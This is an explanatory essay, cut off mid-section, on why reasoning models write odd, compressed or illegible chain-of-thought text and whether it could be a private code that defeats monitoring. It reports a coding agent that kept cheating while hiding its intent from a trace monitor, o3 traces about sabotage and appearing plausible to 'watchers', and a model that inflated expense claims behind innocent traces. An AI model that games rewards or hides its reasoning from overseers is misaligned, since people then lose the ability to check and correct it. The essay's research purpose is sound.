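# Strange Text in AI Reasoning Traces: Shorthand, Useless Habit or Private Code?

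## What is strange reasoning text, and where has it been seen?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Most of that working reads like a person thinking aloud. Over the past two years, researchers and ordinary users have collected passages that read differently: telegraphic notes, English words used in senses not found in any dictionary, one word repeated ten times, a sentence of Chinese in the middle of an English calculation, and some stretches that look like gibberish. Researchers disagree about whether this text is a shorthand that outsiders can still read, a useless habit that training happened to reward, or the start of a code that only the model can use.

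The worst of these passages are usually called *illegible*, meaning that a competent reader cannot follow them. An illegible passage may or may not be useful to the model. Legibility also depends on the reader, since a switch into Chinese is only a problem for people who don't read Chinese.

### Tokens, traces and rewards

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or a syllable, from a fixed list of many thousands. To write, the model computes a probability for every token on the list, and software picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then uses the longer text to compute probabilities for the next token.

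The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is everything the model writes before its final answer. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5 describes models that "produce a long internal chain of thought before responding to the user". Each token becomes input to all the later ones, so the model can use the trace as scratch paper, for example by writing down a sum and using it many lines later.

A model is first trained to imitate an enormous body of human writing, so at that stage it writes its traces in human language. Outcome-based reinforcement learning comes afterwards. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this process in some detail for R1-Zero, the Chinese company's first model of this kind. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and twice that later. A program then checks the final answers by comparing mathematical results with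 known solutions or running code against tests. The model is rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. The reward doesn't depend on anything else about the reasoning.

What matters next is how an attempt did against its siblings. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

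Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 use the tags correctly. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely. Each attempt gets a single score, so a stray word in a correct attempt receives the same score as a clear deduction.

An answer key is enough to check a number, but grading a page of reasoning requires a judge, and at this scale the judge would have to be another neural network. DeepSeek-AI decided against using one for reasoning tasks, on the grounds that models learn to exploit such judges over a long training run and that retraining the judges takes a lot of computing. The company also suspected that human ideas of good reasoning might limit the model. OpenAI has a separate reason for not grading traces. Its *Detecting misbehavior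 in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers lowered a coding agent's reward whenever its trace showed an intention to cheat. The agent still cheated, though less often, and its traces mostly stopped showing that intention.

So nothing in R1-Zero's training directly required a readable trace. A small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model indirectly favoured ordinary language. But DeepSeek-AI gave that penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, after which the penalty no longer counted any earlier drift. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. The company also reported poor readability and traces that mixed English with Chinese. For the successor,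 R1, it added example traces in a conversational style and a reward for keeping to one language. Other laboratories publish much less about their training methods, so we can't assume that they all train this way.

### What the strange text looks like

The mildest kind resembles note-taking. Articles and verbs drop out and sentences shrink to a couple of words, as in "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) quotes this as an example of highly compressed writing, without naming the model. Most programmers could tell that there is a function to write, that the tests may not need all of it, and that the job looks long. OpenAI published a similar sample from its coding agent ("Double-check succession property is just a getter"), but it comes from the run that penalized incriminating traces,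 and the penalty may have influenced the style. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, said traces from a stage before safety training resembled the notes he keeps on his phone, in a private shorthand that had changed over time until probably nobody else could read it.

In other traces, the grammar is mostly intact but the vocabulary has shifted. The best-known case is the word "watchers" in traces from OpenAI's o3. In one test, a trace about whether to sabotage a piece of modelling work includes the line "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests." In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, 1a3orn (2025) interprets "watchers" as the humans who might be looking at the trace. This is close to the word's ordinary meaning, and a reader will pick it up after seeing it a few times.

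The same model also produced passages that can't be read this way. One that Jose quotes reads "we can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and another includes "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". "Disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "vantage" recur often, sometimes more than ten times in a single passage. In one trace that 1a3orn reproduces, a long run of "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" breaks off with "Ok I'm going insane", and the trace then returns to the question in fairly normal English. A commenter under 1a3orn's post pointed to repeated blocks of dots, rather than words, in GPT-5 traces published by the evaluation organisation METR, and noted that nearly every block held exactly 16 dots.

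Language switching drew public attention earlier, with OpenAI's o1. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's newest AI model is switching languages to Chinese and others* that users who asked questions in English saw the reasoning switch to Chinese or Persian before the answer came back in English, on tasks as simple as counting. Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT's Algorithm 'Think' in Chinese?* reported the same behavior. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gives a typical example, in which an English trace changes to Chinese for one step and then back. The Chinese makes sense when translated, stating that the model needs to "find how many numbers between 1 and 100 are multiples of 60".

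*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) measured language mixing in QwQ-32B-preview, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. When the problems were in Chinese, 77.4% of the answers mixed languages, with an average of about seven switches per problem. When the problems were in English, 0.6% of the answers did. Some switches are trivial, such as ending Chinese reasoning with the stock English phrase "Final answer", so the 77.4% is not a rate of confusion. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* found the most mixing when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and both papers found more mixing on harder problems.

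The habit persists in newer models, at least at OpenAI. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that about 0.55% of the reasoning tokens (one in 180) from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model of February 2026, were in a non-Latin script, against 0.016% for GPT-5. The count appears in OpenAI's system card for the model, which a commenter quotes under *The unintelligibility is ours*. Apollo noted that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, and that they were more common when the trace had already fallen into loops.

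Other traces contain runs of tokens with no visible relation to one another. In one published example, DeepSeek's R1 works on a chemistry question about how many organic products a reaction can give. The trace opens in a chatty, orderly way ("Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how many organic products"). Thousands of characters later it contains "the benz Sibelius", apparently "benzyne" with its second half replaced by an unrelated token. Near the end comes "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". Even that passage includes fragments of the problem, and it ends with an answer, 2, in the required format. Jose cut the traces into chunks of about 5,000 characters and graded each for illegibility. In this trace the grades rise from 1 to 8, and across his sample the later parts of a trace were much more likely to be illegible than the beginning.

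The last and most recent variety appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which prints part of a trace on a card puzzle from near the end of Mythos 5's training. Hyphens join nearly all the words, arrows and card symbols stand in for the links between them, and skull emojis appear in clusters wherever a line of play seems to fail. One piece reads "J♦-celling-DELAYED-till-after-chunk?!" Someone who knows the puzzle might be able to follow much of this, perhaps more than they could of o3's "illusions". Anthropic presents the transcript as an extreme example. Such illegible reasoning appeared on long attempts in a few training environments, and this puzzle produced the most extreme text and the highest rate of it. The company describes the released model's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, full of jargon, and in rare cases almost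 completely illegible.

### How widespread it is, and why the cause matters

People disagree about how common strange reasoning text is outside OpenAI. In Jose's tests on difficult science questions, R1, R1-Zero, QwQ and another Qwen model all produced some illegible traces. Six Claude models produced none, though that result dates from 2025, before the card puzzle. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* who had used the DeepSeek models a great deal objected that their traces are in practice far closer to ordinary English than o3's, and said he had seen nothing as strange from any company other than OpenAI. Another reader, commenting on Jose's post, reported difficulty reproducing the R1 results. OpenAI has published few full transcripts from its recent models, so outsiders mostly argue over excerpts that somebody else selected. Those excerpts do not seem to be rare exceptions, though.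 1a3orn cites a count in which "marinade" appeared more than 8,000 times as often in o3's traces on science puzzles as in ordinary human text.

A model that has been writing gibberish often returns to fluent prose when it addresses the user. Jose found that every illegible trace in his sample was followed by a legible answer. Anthropic reports that in Mythos 5's training, the text typically returned to a more normal register shortly before a reply to a human or a call to an outside tool. As Jose points out, this makes it hard to believe that the models have become incoherent just from writing for too long. For R1, the contrast also fits how DeepSeek-AI assigned rewards, because in the later stage of training the company judged helpfulness on the final summary alone.

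The examples above probably have more than one cause. Dropped articles, a Chinese clause that translates cleanly and "Mom likes y'all base abstracts" have little in common except that they slow a reader down. 1a3orn lists six possible causes, says that several may operate at once, and suggests that text that starts as an accident could later become useful.

Reading traces helps people check on models. OpenAI had GPT-4o, an older model, watch a coding agent during training for attempts to subvert its tests, and found the monitor far more effective when it had the agent's trace as well as its actions, partly because the trace so often contained a plain "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports a worry across the industry that this advantage may not survive changes in training. Whether strange text threatens it depends on the cause. A monitor can learn a shorthand,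 and it can skip over a useless habit if it can tell which words are useless. If the text were a private code, the monitor could not recover its real content and might see no sign that anything was missing.

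## What do the three explanations claim, and what does each predict?

We can tell the three explanations apart by asking whether the model uses the content of the strange text to reach its answer and whether an informed outsider could recover that content.

Under the compression explanation, the text carries information that the model needs later, in fewer tokens than ordinary prose would take, and someone who knows the subject and has studied enough traces can work out what it means. Under the vestigial explanation, the model doesn't use the content. The text persists because it once accompanied attempts that earned a reward, and an outsider who looks for a hidden meaning will find none. Under the covert-encoding explanation, the model does use the content, but outsiders can't work out what it means by reading it. A private scheme could arise without any intention to hide anything, simply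 because nothing in training favoured a public one.

In an invented example, the word "marinade" appears in the middle of a long calculation. This would be compression if the word has come to mean "check the units" and a reader who has seen it twenty times can work that out. The word would be vestigial if the model would carry on in the same way with any other word in its place, or with none. It would be a covert encoding if the choice of "marinade" over "vantage" records which of two methods failed earlier, the model relies on that record, and no amount of reading would reveal it.

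Researchers call text *load-bearing* when the model needs its content to reach the answer. Readable text can fail this test. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on computer-generated school arithmetic but paired every problem with the worked solution to a different one. The models learned to write out solutions to the wrong problem and still answered 82% of the questions correctly. They got nearly every problem of up to four operations right, but only 30% of those with eleven operations and 20% of those with fifteen. On the easy problems, the models must have worked out the answer internally. The mismatch came from the training data rather than from reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary traces contain text the model doesn't need. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) defined the importance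 of a reasoning step as the change in expected reward from including it, and found that a step's wording only partly revealed its importance.

Who counts as an informed outsider is less settled. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) says that earlier work defines legibility inconsistently: some researchers ask people whether they can follow a trace, and others use an AI judge instead. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) includes another definition, by West and colleagues, under which a trace is intelligible if a weaker model can take over halfway through and continue without a catastrophic loss of performance. These standards can give different results for the same text, since a strong model may follow notes that a weaker one can't.

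An informed outsider here means a person or a model that knows the subject and has read many traces from the same source, but can't look inside the model that wrote them. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) explores decoding encoded reasoning with tools that examine a model's internal activity. If only those tools can recover the content, the text still counts as a covert encoding, because an informed outsider couldn't read it.

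### How the published lists fit

Researchers have drawn up several lists of their own, and their terms don't match. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, one such taxonomy, grew out of conversations in which some people took "neuralese" to mean long chains of internal activity and others an alien language written out in tokens.

Arun Jose gives three hypotheses in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*: the text may be a meaningless artifact of unstable training, vestigial reasoning (in a disputed sense), or complex steganography. Steganography normally means hiding a message inside innocent-looking text, but Jose uses the label both for models that compress information to perform better and for models that reason in concepts with no easy translation into human language. The first belongs under compression if a reader could learn to unpack the information, and the second belongs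 under covert encoding. The model doesn't use a meaningless artifact, just as it doesn't use vestigial text, but the artifact appears because something went wrong in training, and reward need not have preserved it.

Jose considered steganography unlikely, mainly because illegible traces were no more accurate than legible ones. That is a reasonable argument against a language superior to English, but a weaker one against a covert encoding, which the model could be using even if it worked no better than English, or worse. Jose has since made much the same point in the discussion under *r1 cot illegibility revisited*. In that post, the blogger nostalgebraist reran part of Jose's study through a different hosting company and found DeepSeek's R1 almost entirely legible. Jose conceded that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. The hypotheses don't depend on those results.

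1a3orn gives six explanations, two of which fit easily into the three-part scheme. "Spandrels", a word biologists use for features that arose as by-products, are vestigial text. 1a3orn compares the model to an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and then wears red socks to every important game. "Deliberate obfuscation" is covert encoding with the added motive of stopping the people who read the model's traces from understanding them.

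1a3orn doubts that models are doing this and sees no way for the habit to develop unless developers adjust the model based on what its traces contain. Another reason for doubt is that models are bad at controlling their traces. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study in which OpenAI and several universities told 13 models to change their reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. A model that can't avoid a word on request would probably struggle to use a cipher on purpose. But the result provides little evidence about whether training could gradually produce a code that the model didn't intend.

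"New better language" covers both compression and covert encoding. 1a3orn imagines a model that first uses a few English words in slightly unusual senses, as o3 does with "watchers", then more words in stranger senses, until the whole text is opaque. The model would use the content throughout, though an outsider might be able to follow only the early stages.

A private code can look like ordinary text. One commenter under 1a3orn's post pointed out that a model could write "firm plan", "robust plan", "sound plan" or any of five similar phrases, and that a choice among eight options can carry three bits of information. 1a3orn replied that these adjectives differ in meaning, and asked why a model would add a hidden code to distinctions that are already useful. That seems a good reason to expect such codes to be rare, but it doesn't rule them out. Strange text also isn't proof of a private code.

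### Cases that fit none of the three

A model runs its whole network once for every token it writes, a step known as a forward pass. More tokens therefore mean more computation before the answer, even if the tokens are a row of dots. Researchers call these *filler tokens*, and *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that extra tokens can help even models not specially trained to use them. 1a3orn's "context refresh" is a related idea. When a model has kept returning to the same approach for pages, all that text influences what it writes next. A few hundred tokens of nonsense would push the old reasoning further back and might make a fresh start easier. The o3 trace with "Ok I'm going insane" in the middle could be an example.

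In both cases the text helps regardless of what it says, so neither compression nor covert encoding applies. Calling it vestigial would also be misleading, because the model would do worse without it. Context refresh predicts that the odd words will come in large blocks and be less common in models that can call outside tools, since a tool call also interrupts a rut.

1a3orn's "natural drift" is awkward for a different reason. It describes how the text became strange but leaves open what the text does now. The language of people isolated on an island for four centuries would similarly change, but not necessarily in ways that suited the island better.

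Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give drift a formal definition:

language drift = average over prompts of KL(human text ‖ model's text)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model's probabilities predict what people write. It is zero when the two match and has no upper limit. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the expected reward depends only on the total probability of the correct answer, summed over every trace that might precede it. The traces can therefore move arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the reward. Training a model to imitate supplied traces puts a ceiling on the drift. Sullivan and Koller say that their proof shows only that reinforcement learning allows unlimited drift, not that it causes any.

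They then trained three small models on school mathematics, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitation, and asked other models to guess each final answer from part of the trace, without seeing the question. The traces from reinforcement learning were harder to use for the Llama and Gemma models, but there was almost no difference for Qwen. Before this training, Qwen could already solve most of the problems it later got right, and training largely taught it to stop after answering.

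In their most relevant experiment, Sullivan and Koller repeated each training run five times with different random seeds and had the resulting models read one another's traces. Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning understood traces from other runs of the same training less well than imitation-trained models did. Some of this gap is expected, because the imitation-trained models had all copied the same worked solutions. But if separate runs do drift in different directions, a reader would have to study the particular model that wrote a trace, since knowing a closely related model might not be enough. Sullivan and Koller also checked that the models were using their traces to reach answers, so drifted text isn't necessarily useless.

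A drifted word may work as well as the word it replaced. The model then uses it and an outsider may be able to learn it, but it saves nothing, so it doesn't quite fit the compression explanation. The same is true of some apparent shorthand. *The unintelligibility is ours* includes a passage of clipped notes from a DeepSeek model that is slightly longer, in tokens, than the same passage written out in full. Sullivan and Koller give an example from the prose that Anthropic's Claude models write for users: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." The plain version is "Only owners can merge."

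The last item on 1a3orn's list, "conflicting shards", concerns two learned habits that work separately but interfere with each other when a question triggers both. People experience something similar when they try to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The resulting text would be a mistake that the model doesn't use and that reward needn't have preserved. 1a3orn expects it mostly on unusual questions, such as those that combine two subjects, and doesn't expect it to increase much during training.

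### The dispute over "vestigial"

Caleb Biddulph introduced the term in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, by analogy with organs that lost their function during evolution. His test case is a model that plays a loan officer. It was rewarded in training for following an unstated rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants, and learned to do so while writing about other things in its traces. Biddulph predicted that the finished model would hardly need those traces. Andy Arditi, one of the researchers behind the loan experiment, tested this by forcing the model to begin its reply with the recommendation. The model followed the rule 99.5% of the time with its trace and 73.6% without it, or 81.3% without it when the instructions no longer asked for reasoning.

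Biddulph attributes the remaining loss to an *off-distribution effect*, meaning that a situation unlike anything in its training confused the model. Rewording the instructions restored nearly eight points without restoring any reasoning, which gives him some support. The loss isn't trivial, though. If the rule approved about half of the applicants, guessing would score 50%, and a fall from 99.5% to 81.3% would remove more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing. A commenter under the post described a clearer case, though without figures. A model that filed expense claims earned more reward for larger claims and a penalty for openly planning to lie. It learned to inflate the claims while writing innocent-looking traces, and it kept inflating them when the commenter scrambled or deleted the traces.

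Jose adopted the word "vestigial" but changed its meaning. He argued that vestigial tokens are not part of the reasoning but still help, perhaps by triggering forward passes in which the reasoning takes place, or by nudging the model towards its next step. Biddulph objected in a comment on Jose's post that "vestigially useful" was a contradiction, because "vestigial" implies "useless". He allowed that a useless token could still matter in a loose sense, because a model used to seeing it might be confused by its absence.

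Biddulph suggests testing whether the illegible tokens are useful by retraining the model on traces with those tokens removed, or replaced with dots in case they served as filler. Deleting them without retraining can't settle the question, because accuracy would fall either way. If the tokens were useless, the retrained model should adapt to their absence and perform about as well as before. Another commenter, who also doubted that the tokens were useful, was 90% confident that this retraining would reduce the performance of the models in Jose's study by no more than 3%. Jose guessed that the loss would exceed 3% for any model whose traces were as illegible as o3's. He had planned to run a version of the experiment but never did.

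From here on, *vestigial* has Biddulph's meaning: the trained model does not use the content of the text, and any harm from removing the text is an off-distribution effect. Jose's triggers are filler tokens if any token would set off the useful computation, but if it has to be a particular token, the model is using the content, even if that content is very thin. A commenter under 1a3orn's post gave a human example of such a cue, chanting "math math math" to get into the right frame of mind. The trick would presumably stop working if the word were replaced with a row of dots.

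### What each explanation predicts

The table includes filler as a fourth column because researchers who ignored it could easily mistake it for one of the other three. The entries are tendencies, and they assume the model has had a chance to get used to any change in its traces.

| Test | Compression | Vestigial | Covert encoding | Filler or context refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the strange text | Accuracy falls | Little or no change | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls somewhat |
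| Paraphrase it into plain language | Little change, if the paraphraser understands it | Little or no change | Accuracy falls | Little change, if the length stays similar |
| Compare its length with plain prose | Fewer tokens | No saving | No firm prediction | No saving |
| Let outsiders study many traces | They learn to read it | They find no stable meaning | They still can't read it | They find no stable meaning |
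| Penalize long traces | The text gets denser | The text mostly disappears | The text gets denser and stays opaque | The text shrinks, at some cost in accuracy |
| Tell the model that someone is monitoring it | No change | No change | More strange text if the model is hiding on purpose, otherwise no change | No change |
| Count word frequencies | A curve like that of human language | No particular curve | A similar curve if words act as the symbols | No particular curve, but large blocks |

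Deletion separates vestigial text from the other two kinds but doesn't distinguish shorthand from a code. Paraphrasing is better for that, because a faithful rewording preserves the meaning of shorthand but destroys a code that depends on exact wording. The paraphraser has to understand the shorthand, though, since a bad paraphrase would also lower accuracy and make the shorthand look like a code.

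People disagree about the length penalty, a rule that lowers the reward for longer reasoning. A commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* guessed that a strong penalty would remove most tokens that don't help, and might leave some slightly steganographic reasoning behind. Biddulph agreed that it would probably remove vestigial text, but advised against it because the pressure to fit more reasoning into fewer tokens could teach a model to write in a private code. He also noted that for a task as simple as the loan decisions, training would probably end with no trace at all. If both are right, strange text that persists under a heavy penalty is unlikely to be vestigial, but the penalty may also have changed the text that the experimenter wanted to explain.

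1a3orn offers a rough check for whether a model uses odd words to hide its thoughts from monitoring. If it does, it should use them more on alignment puzzles, where a person might well be reading, than on science questions. But o3 overused "marinade" slightly less on the alignment puzzles (6,943 times the ordinary rate, against 8,344 for science), the opposite of what deliberate obfuscation predicts. The check doesn't test for unintentional encoding, which wouldn't be expected to change with whether someone might be reading.

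Training a model against a monitor differs from telling it about one. Under the penalty for incriminating traces, OpenAI's coding agent began writing long traces that looked like honest attempts at the problem and ended with barely a hint of the cheating to come. Biddulph at first assumed that such a long trace must contain a hidden code. He later decided that the honest-looking part was probably a useless leftover from a stage when the agent really was trying to solve the problem. He presents this as speculation, but it means that a suspicious change under monitoring could be vestigial rather than covert.

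The word-frequency test uses the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, a regularity in human languages. A word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (*r* + *b*)^*a*, where *r* is the word's rank in order of frequency, *a* and *b* are constants, and *a* is close to 1. 1a3orn argues that any working language should follow this curve, whereas spandrels and context refresh need not. I would give a match little weight and a clear mismatch more, because even random typing produces a similar curve if you treat the letters between spaces as words.

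Each of these tests can give different results for different parts of the same trace. Jose suggests that in an o3 line such as "Provide disclaim disclaim watchers", a well-informed monitor could pick out "watchers" while the words around it do nothing. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who has read a great many of OpenAI's traces, estimates that the odd words are close to their English sense about a third of the time and otherwise too vague to pin down (reported by Techno 之王, 2026, in *人类，越来越难理解AI*, an article on the Chinese site ifeng). The vague words might be vestigial, filler or code, or a mix of these.

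The same words can change their role during training. 1a3orn describes how a repeated word could start as a spandrel, be reinforced because it happens to help the model when it is stuck, and then become part of an efficient way of reasoning. Biddulph's account of the loan model allows for the opposite change. Early in training, mentioning an applicant's nationality in the trace makes the rewarded decision more likely. Once the model has learned to apply the rule in a single forward pass, the same sentence no longer affects the decision.

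## How can reinforcement learning keep text that does no work?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores each attempt as a whole, so useless words in a successful trace get the same credit as useful ones. But a useless word should appear about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, so the credit and penalties should cancel out. The vestigial explanation for why strange text persists is therefore incomplete without a reason why they sometimes don't.

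### How one score reaches every word

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question and gets four right. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Some other methods estimate a separate value for each point in the text.

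Suppose the word "marinade" appears once in each of four attempts, three of them correct and one wrong. The pushes on the word add up to 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = +2, so training makes it more likely, even if it contributed nothing to any of the attempts.

If the word has no connection with success, this was luck. Four attempts out of eight can contain the word in 70 different ways, all equally likely:

| Correct attempts with the word | Wrong attempts with the word | Net push | Ways, out of 70 |
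|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | +4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | +2 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 36 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 16 |
| 0 | 4 | −4 | 1 |

The expected push is zero however many attempts are correct, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. But on any one question, the word has about a one in four chance of an upward push and the same chance of a downward one.

Over many questions, the average push per appearance shrinks towards zero, but the total doesn't. After 100 such questions, the word will typically have drifted about 15 units up or down over its 400 appearances. This imbalance is small, and a real training step dilutes it further by pooling many questions (32 in R1-Zero's case). However, a word that drifts upwards also appears more often, which exposes it to larger pushes in both directions. A word that drifts down soon stops appearing. A typical model has more than 100,000 tokens to choose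 from, so a few could keep drifting upwards for a long time by chance.

Training can also change a model when the expected push is zero. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment with two versions of the open model OLMo-2, an earlier one trained mostly on web text and a later one trained further on curated material. Both learned from the same recorded responses, with the same randomly assigned rewards. When the earlier version had written the responses, the later version's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the earlier version's ended no higher than 9.5%. The rewards carried no information about which responses were good, so the difference must come from what each version had learned before. The experiment measured accuracy rather than odd vocabulary, but it weakens the assumption that random pushes cancel out.

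### What makes a chance association last

Luck has the most influence when successes are scarce. If only one attempt in eight is correct, the standard deviation falls to 0.33 and the lone success gets an advantage of about +2.6. Everything in that attempt receives the extra credit, and there is no second success to show which parts were unnecessary. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that 83% of a small Llama model's attempts at a set of programming problems earned no reward. On problems that hard, training depends heavily on a few successes, including any unnecessary text in them. Small groups also make the advantage estimates noisier. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the variability of these estimates depends on the group's size and on how much its rewards differ.

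When a model picks a rare word, training also changes that word's score by an unusually large amount. The model computes a raw score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities. When it picks a token with probability *p*, training pushes that token's score up or down in proportion to advantage × (1 − *p*). Suppose the model gives the expected word a 99% chance and an odd word 1%. If it picks the odd word in an attempt with an advantage of +1, the odd word's score gets a push of 0.99. If it picks the expected word with the same advantage, the odd word's score gets a push of −0.01. Over 100 such choices, one push of 0.99 offsets 99 pushes of −0.01, but training may end before they balance. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that rare tokens have a disproportionate influence on training for this reason.

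*STAPO* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) withholds credit from certain unlikely tokens in correct attempts by excluding them from the update. These are tokens that the model gave a probability below 0.2% at points where the next token was otherwise fairly predictable. They are usually slips of the random sampling, and made up about one in 10,000 tokens. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters trained this way averaged 61.0% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, against 50.7% with JustRL, a similar training recipe without the exclusion. With a sampling method that avoids unlikely tokens, the gap narrowed to 60.2% against 56.4%.

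This supports the idea that stray tokens receive unearned credit. It's weaker evidence that those tokens had no effect on the answer, because Liu and colleagues chose them by their probabilities and didn't check what each one did. Withholding credit from every improbable token made performance worse, so some of them were useful.

Training can reinforce an odd word without luck if the word tends to accompany good reasoning. For example, a model might often write "marinade" just before it checks its arithmetic. The checks raise its success rate, so on question after question the word appears in three of the four correct attempts and one of the four wrong ones. The net push toward the word is +2 each time, so the pushes add up instead of canceling out. The push fades only when the word is no longer more common in correct attempts than in wrong ones, for example because the model has learned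 to check its work in every attempt, and by then the word may be a habit.

Repetition amplifies training's effect on a word. Language models tend to repeat words already in the text, so one "marinade" makes a second more likely. Each appearance gets the attempt's full advantage, so ten repeats bring ten updates, which favor the word if the attempt was lucky and discourage it if the attempt was unlucky.

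Meta's report on its coding model, *CWM* (2025), notes that longer attempts are more likely to fail. Strange text is most common late in long traces, so it should receive more blame than credit, which would discourage it. But the original form of GRPO weakens this correction by dividing each attempt's contribution by its length, so padding a wrong attempt dilutes the blame on each token. A wrong attempt's −1 becomes −0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens, but only −0.0001 over 10,000. Meta removed this division from its version of GRPO to avoid rewarding length on hard problems.

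A habit can also persist when the model succeeds. Once a model gets every attempt at a question right, all the advantages are zero again, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages the useless text in those attempts.

### A loan officer that no longer needs its reasons

Caleb Biddulph's loan example in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* shows how this might happen with a whole trace rather than a single word. Suppose the unstated rule is to approve Canadian applicants and reject American ones.

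Early in training, the model hasn't learned the rule. It approves some Canadians by chance, perhaps after praising their savings, and training then makes both the approval and the remarks about savings more likely. In other traces, the model may mention nationality and reach the right decision more reliably, so training reinforces those traces too. Meanwhile, the model may be learning to apply the rule internally as it writes its recommendation. Biddulph describes a race between the two methods. If the internal one becomes reliable first, traces that mention nationality get no more reward than traces that don't, and the mixture of traces at that point tends to persist.

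Andy Arditi and his colleagues have some evidence for the first half of this account. They varied the rule and measured how often the model mentioned the relevant attribute before and after training. Training tended to increase the mentions when using the attribute had initially been associated with correct decisions, and to reduce them when it had been associated with wrong ones. Under a sensible rule, such as approving applicants with a positive net income, a model that brings up income will usually decide correctly. Under the reverse rule, bringing up income usually leads it to the wrong decision, and it does better if it gets distracted by the applicant's master's degree. Training can then reinforce talk about the degree, which has nothing to do with the rule.

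For the second half, Biddulph relies on Arditi's test, in which the trained model's agreement with the rule fell from 99.5% to 81.3% when it had to answer at once. He attributes the fall to the unfamiliar situation, but he also mentions that the model could learn to put some sign in its trace when the applicant is Canadian and look for that sign when it decides. Part of the fall would then come from removing the sign. He regards such a process as internal reasoning with extra steps, but the sign would still be content that the model uses. Biddulph's retraining test, with the whole trace removed, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

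Deciding on a loan by nationality is also far easier than most tasks people give reasoning models. A commenter asked whether vestigial reasoning would appear in a proof that takes 20 lines. Biddulph suggested that a model might become able to do five lines' worth of work in one step and still write out all 20. Only some of the lines would then matter, with useless ones between them, which is harder to detect than a trace that is entirely useless.

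Meta guarded against a similar problem when it trained CWM. It removed mathematics questions that the model had answered correctly in all 32 attempts without writing any reasoning. It did this to save computation and to reduce the risk of reinforcing wrong reasoning that happened to come before a memorized answer.

### Can researchers produce the effect on purpose?

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, published in January 2026, reports the most direct attempt to produce a model that reasons successfully in text nobody can read. The researchers, from the mentoring programme SPAR, wanted to study such a model. They started with two small Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They then trained these with GRPO, typically using 128 questions per step and five attempts per question. The questions came from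 GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and Big-Math, a larger set that includes olympiad problems. Another model, Grok 4 Fast, graded the readability of the traces from 0 to 100.

Raising the sampling temperature, which controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens, worked best. At temperature *T*, a token with probability *p* gets a new probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). A token that is 1,000 times less likely than the most likely token at the normal temperature of 1 is only 100 times less likely at 1.5. The researchers also tried an entropy bonus, which increases the reward when the model spreads probability more evenly across possible next tokens.

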